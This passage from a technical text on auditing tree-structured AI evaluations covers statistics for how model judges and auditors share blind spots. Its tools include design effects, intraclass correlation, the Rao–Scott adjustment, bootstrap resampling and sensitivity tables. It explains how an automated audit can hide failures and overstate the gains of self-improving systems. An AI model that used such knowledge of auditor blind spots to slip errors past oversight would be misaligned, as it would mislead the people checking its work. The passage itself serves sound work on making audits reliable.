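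Those figures suggest how an automated audit could hide a shallow failure. Suppose an evaluator uses a small open-weight model at the three deepest levels and a frontier model above them, and a frontier model from another company audits both. At the study's average accuracies, the auditor would miss about 14% of the small model's errors and 48% of the frontier model's. (This calculation is not in the paper.) If the counts in the six-level example were the true ones, these misses would reduce the statistic from 16.3 to about 4.6, even before counting the correct verdicts that the auditor wrongly rejected.

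A different kind of model may not make independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with Jev, a model of another type that also grades work against rubrics. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. Some of these errors may reflect unstated conventions or disagreement among the human raters, but the study could not separate the causes.

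Humans and models also find some of the same cases difficult. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, used two language models to mark answers. The two shared about two-thirds of their errors, and both accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected. When the models disagreed, people also disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as when the models agreed. Human experts may therefore make some of the same mistakes as models, although the people in this study caught some errors that both models missed.

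The same bias can affect the check after a repair. If an operator tunes the chapter step until a model judge likes its verdicts and then audits it with a similar judge, the measured improvement may partly reflect the judges' shared taste. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, derive the size of this effect for AI systems that improve themselves. Let B be the bias of the judge used during development, and let s be the share of that bias that the audit grader has too. (They write s as λ.) If the audit grader's other errors average out, then

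$$
\text{audited gain}-\text{true gain}=s\left(B_{\text{after}}-B_{\text{before}}\right)\quad\text{on average.}
$$

If tuning raises the development judge's bias in the system's favour by 4 points and the audit grader shares half of that increase, the audit overstates the gain by 2 points. New test cases don't remove this bias, and a grader from another company may still share some of it, so s may not be zero. The operator can measure s only against a reference with unrelated errors, such as a program that tests the claimed property, a set of cases with known answers, or experts whose agreement has been measured.

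Such references are scarce where the work has no simple right answer. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their systems as self-improving. Of the 25 that included open-ended tasks, one used only human raters for the final audit, four used only model judges, fifteen used a mixture of graders, and five recorded no audit beyond the development tasks. These counts are approximate because a language model proposed most of the classifications and people reviewed only some of them.

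To find out whether experts miss more errors near the root, an operator can mix verdicts known to be wrong into the audit at every level. Natural mistakes exposed by later facts or an independent test work best, because catching an obvious planted error is little evidence about shared blind spots. If the expert catches a share c of the known errors at some level, dividing the observed error rate there by c corrects for the misses. The correction is unreliable when c is low. If an expert misses 75% of errors at the root, each error found there counts as four, so finding two more or two fewer by chance would change the estimate by eight. Adding a second expert who works only from the source material, without the evaluator's reasons, would reduce the correlation itself.

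### Several audits from one tree

Even when every estimate is unbiased, correlated errors can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Checking 20 claims in one report takes an expert less work than checking one claim in each of 20 reports, because the expert has only one report to read. But if that report is unusually hard, the expert's 20 verdicts will tend to be wrong together.

The *design effect* measures this loss. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* defines it as the variance of an estimate from a clustered sample, divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. When every tree supplies the same number of audits, it is

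$$
D=1+(m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}.
$$

Here m is the number of judgments audited per tree at one level. ICC, the *intraclass correlation*, is the correlation between the errors of two judgments from the same tree at that level. It is 0 if a judgment's chance of being wrong doesn't depend on which tree it is in, and 1 if the judgments in each tree are either all right or all wrong.

With 20 audits per tree and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so 100 audits carry about as much information as 34 independent ones. Applying this design effect to every level of the six-level example cuts the statistic from 16.3 to about 5.6, below the threshold of a little over 6. The best split's share of the profile likelihood falls from about 95% to 57%. The estimated failure point is still level 4, but the operator can no longer be confident in that estimate.

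Hossain and colleagues made ten judges by running five open-weight language models with two kinds of prompt each, and had them vote on which of two responses was better. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, which gives a design effect of 2.85. The researchers then repeatedly drew sets of 100 response pairs and ran two significance tests on each set. One test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, and the other treated each pair as one observation. On one type of question, the first test found a significant difference in 79% of the sets and the second in 52%. On mathematics and precise instruction-following, the two tests almost always led to the same conclusion, so the harm from treating votes as independent depends on the type of question.

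A single design effect for the whole evaluation tree is too crude, because the levels near the root have few judgments to audit. If each judgment in the six-level example has three children, a tree has one judgment at the root, three at level 5 and nine at level 4, so the number of audits per tree (m) can't exceed 1, 3 and 9 at those levels. With an ICC of 0.1, the design effects at those limits are 1, 1.2 and 1.8, while the three deepest levels could still have 20 audits per tree and a design effect of 2.9. Using these separate values gives a statistic of 7.5 and a share of 66% for the best split. Correlation within a tree doesn't reduce the information from root audits, but each root audit needs a new tree.

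The ICC may also differ between levels. *Methods for dealing with unequal cluster sizes in cluster randomized trials* reports that, in simulations, the ICC of a yes-or-no outcome depends on how common the outcome is. In the earlier example with 20% hard trees, the ICC of new errors is 0 at the leaves, where all trees have the same error rate, and about 0.18 at the failing levels. An operator who measured the ICC at the leaves would wrongly conclude that clustering was harmless.

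Filtering also leaves some trees with many usable judgments and others with few. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, the plan for a stroke study, uses a version of the formula for unequal groups,

$$
D=1+\mathrm{ICC}\left[(cv^2+1)\,\bar m-1\right],
$$

where m̄ is the average number per group and cv is the standard deviation of that number divided by its average. If the average is 20 audits per tree, the ICC is 0.1 and cv is 0.5, the design effect rises from 2.9 to 3.4.

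Operators can avoid most of the loss by spreading their audits over more trees. With two audits per tree at a level, an ICC of 0.1 gives a design effect of only 1.1. But if the expert needs hours to become familiar with each report, a larger number of correlated audits may be the better choice.

#### The Rao–Scott adjustment

Rao and Scott (1992) proposed a way to estimate the design effect from the data and then use ordinary tests. For one level of the tree, suppose the expert audits n judgments from C trees and finds a share p of them wrong. Tree j supplies n_j of the audits and has m_j errors. The estimated design effect is

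$$
D=\frac{C}{C-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_j (m_j-n_jp)^2}{n\,p(1-p)}.
$$

The operator divides the numbers of audits and errors by D and puts the results into a standard formula, such as the Cochran–Armitage test. For example, ten trees might supply ten audits each, with 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 errors. The overall error rate is 10% and D is about 4.0, so the level counts as about 25 audits with 2.5 errors.

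Rare errors make D unstable. If the same 100 audits contained only two errors, D would be 0.9 if the errors were in different trees and 2.0 if they were in the same tree, so a single coincidence would halve the apparent amount of evidence. An operator with so few errors might do better to assume a plausible ICC or combine levels that should behave alike.

The method also assumes that the groups it compares are independent, so the audits at different levels must come from different trees. If the expert audits every level of the same trees, a hard tree will tend to raise the error counts at several levels together. Part of that variation cancels when the operator compares levels, but the Rao–Scott adjustment does not account for this cancellation.

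#### Resampling whole trees

Resampling whole trees can handle audits that share trees across levels. It is a form of the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed data. Kohli did something similar with the nine judges by resampling whole items, each with all its verdicts. For an audit of 60 trees, the operator would:

1. Draw 60 trees at random from the audited ones, putting each back after it is drawn, so some appear several times and others not at all.
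2. Include all the audits from each drawn tree, at every level.
3. Recalculate the local error rates, and fit the change-point or trend model again.
4. Record the estimated failure point, including "none" if the model finds no failure.
5. Repeat this several thousand times.

If level 4 is the estimated failure point in 70% of the samples and level 5 in 25%, the estimate depends on which trees entered the audit. These shares describe how stable the estimate is and aren't posterior probabilities. With only five or ten trees, the shares would be unreliable too, however many judgments the expert had checked in each tree.

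The earlier simulation of a significance threshold scattered all the errors at random among the audits. It should instead scatter each tree's errors only among that tree's audits, so that hard trees keep their high error counts but any relationship between errors and levels disappears. This method still breaks up clusters of errors within a tree, such as three siblings with the same mistake, so the threshold may be somewhat too low.

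Neither method corrects a biased audit. If filtering has removed the hard cases or the expert shares the evaluator's mistakes, every resampled audit will contain the same bias.

### Reporting the failure point over a range of correlations

Operators rarely know these correlations precisely. A *sensitivity analysis* repeats the calculation over a plausible range of values to find where the conclusion changes. The table does this for clustering in the six-level example, with 20 audits per tree at each of the three deepest levels and 9, 3 and 1 at the levels above.

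| Assumed ICC | Estimated failure point | Statistic | Best split's share of profile likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Level 4 | 16.3 | 95% |
| 0.05 | Level 4 | 10.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | Level 4 | 7.5 | 66% |
| 0.2 | Level 4 | 4.9 | 50% |

The estimated failure point does not move, but at an ICC of 0.2 the audit no longer gives good evidence of any failure. A pilot audit with several judgments per tree would show which rows are realistic.

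The assumed sibling correlation can change the estimated failure point. The next table returns to the five-level tree with perfectly correlated siblings and a true local error rate of 12% at depth 1 and the root. Each estimate starts from the same raw disagreement rates, with ρ = 0.5 taken as known and a tolerance of 5%.

| Assumed sibling correlation | Depth 2 | Depth 1 | Root | Levels above tolerance |
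|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3% | 9.1% | 2.8% | Depth 1 only |
| 0.25 | 0.3% | 9.8% | 5.3% | Depth 1 and root |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 10.6% | 7.6% | Depth 1 and root |
| 1 | 2.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% | Depth 1 and root |

The raw rates point to a fault at depth 1 alone when the correlation is below about 0.22, and to a failure that continues to the root when it is above that value.

For shared expert errors, the operator can report the miss rate that would change the result. If the expert finds 3 errors in 100 usable root audits and the tolerance is 5%, the root would exceed the tolerance if the expert had missed more than 40% of its errors. The operator can then test the expert on verdicts known to be wrong to see whether a miss rate that high is plausible. For persistent hard cases, the most useful comparison is between filtering and substitution at the same level, starting just above the suspected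 failure point. In the earlier example, filtering and substitution would give 4.3% and 7.6% at depth 2, and that gap would be a reason not to treat depth 3 as the only faulty level.
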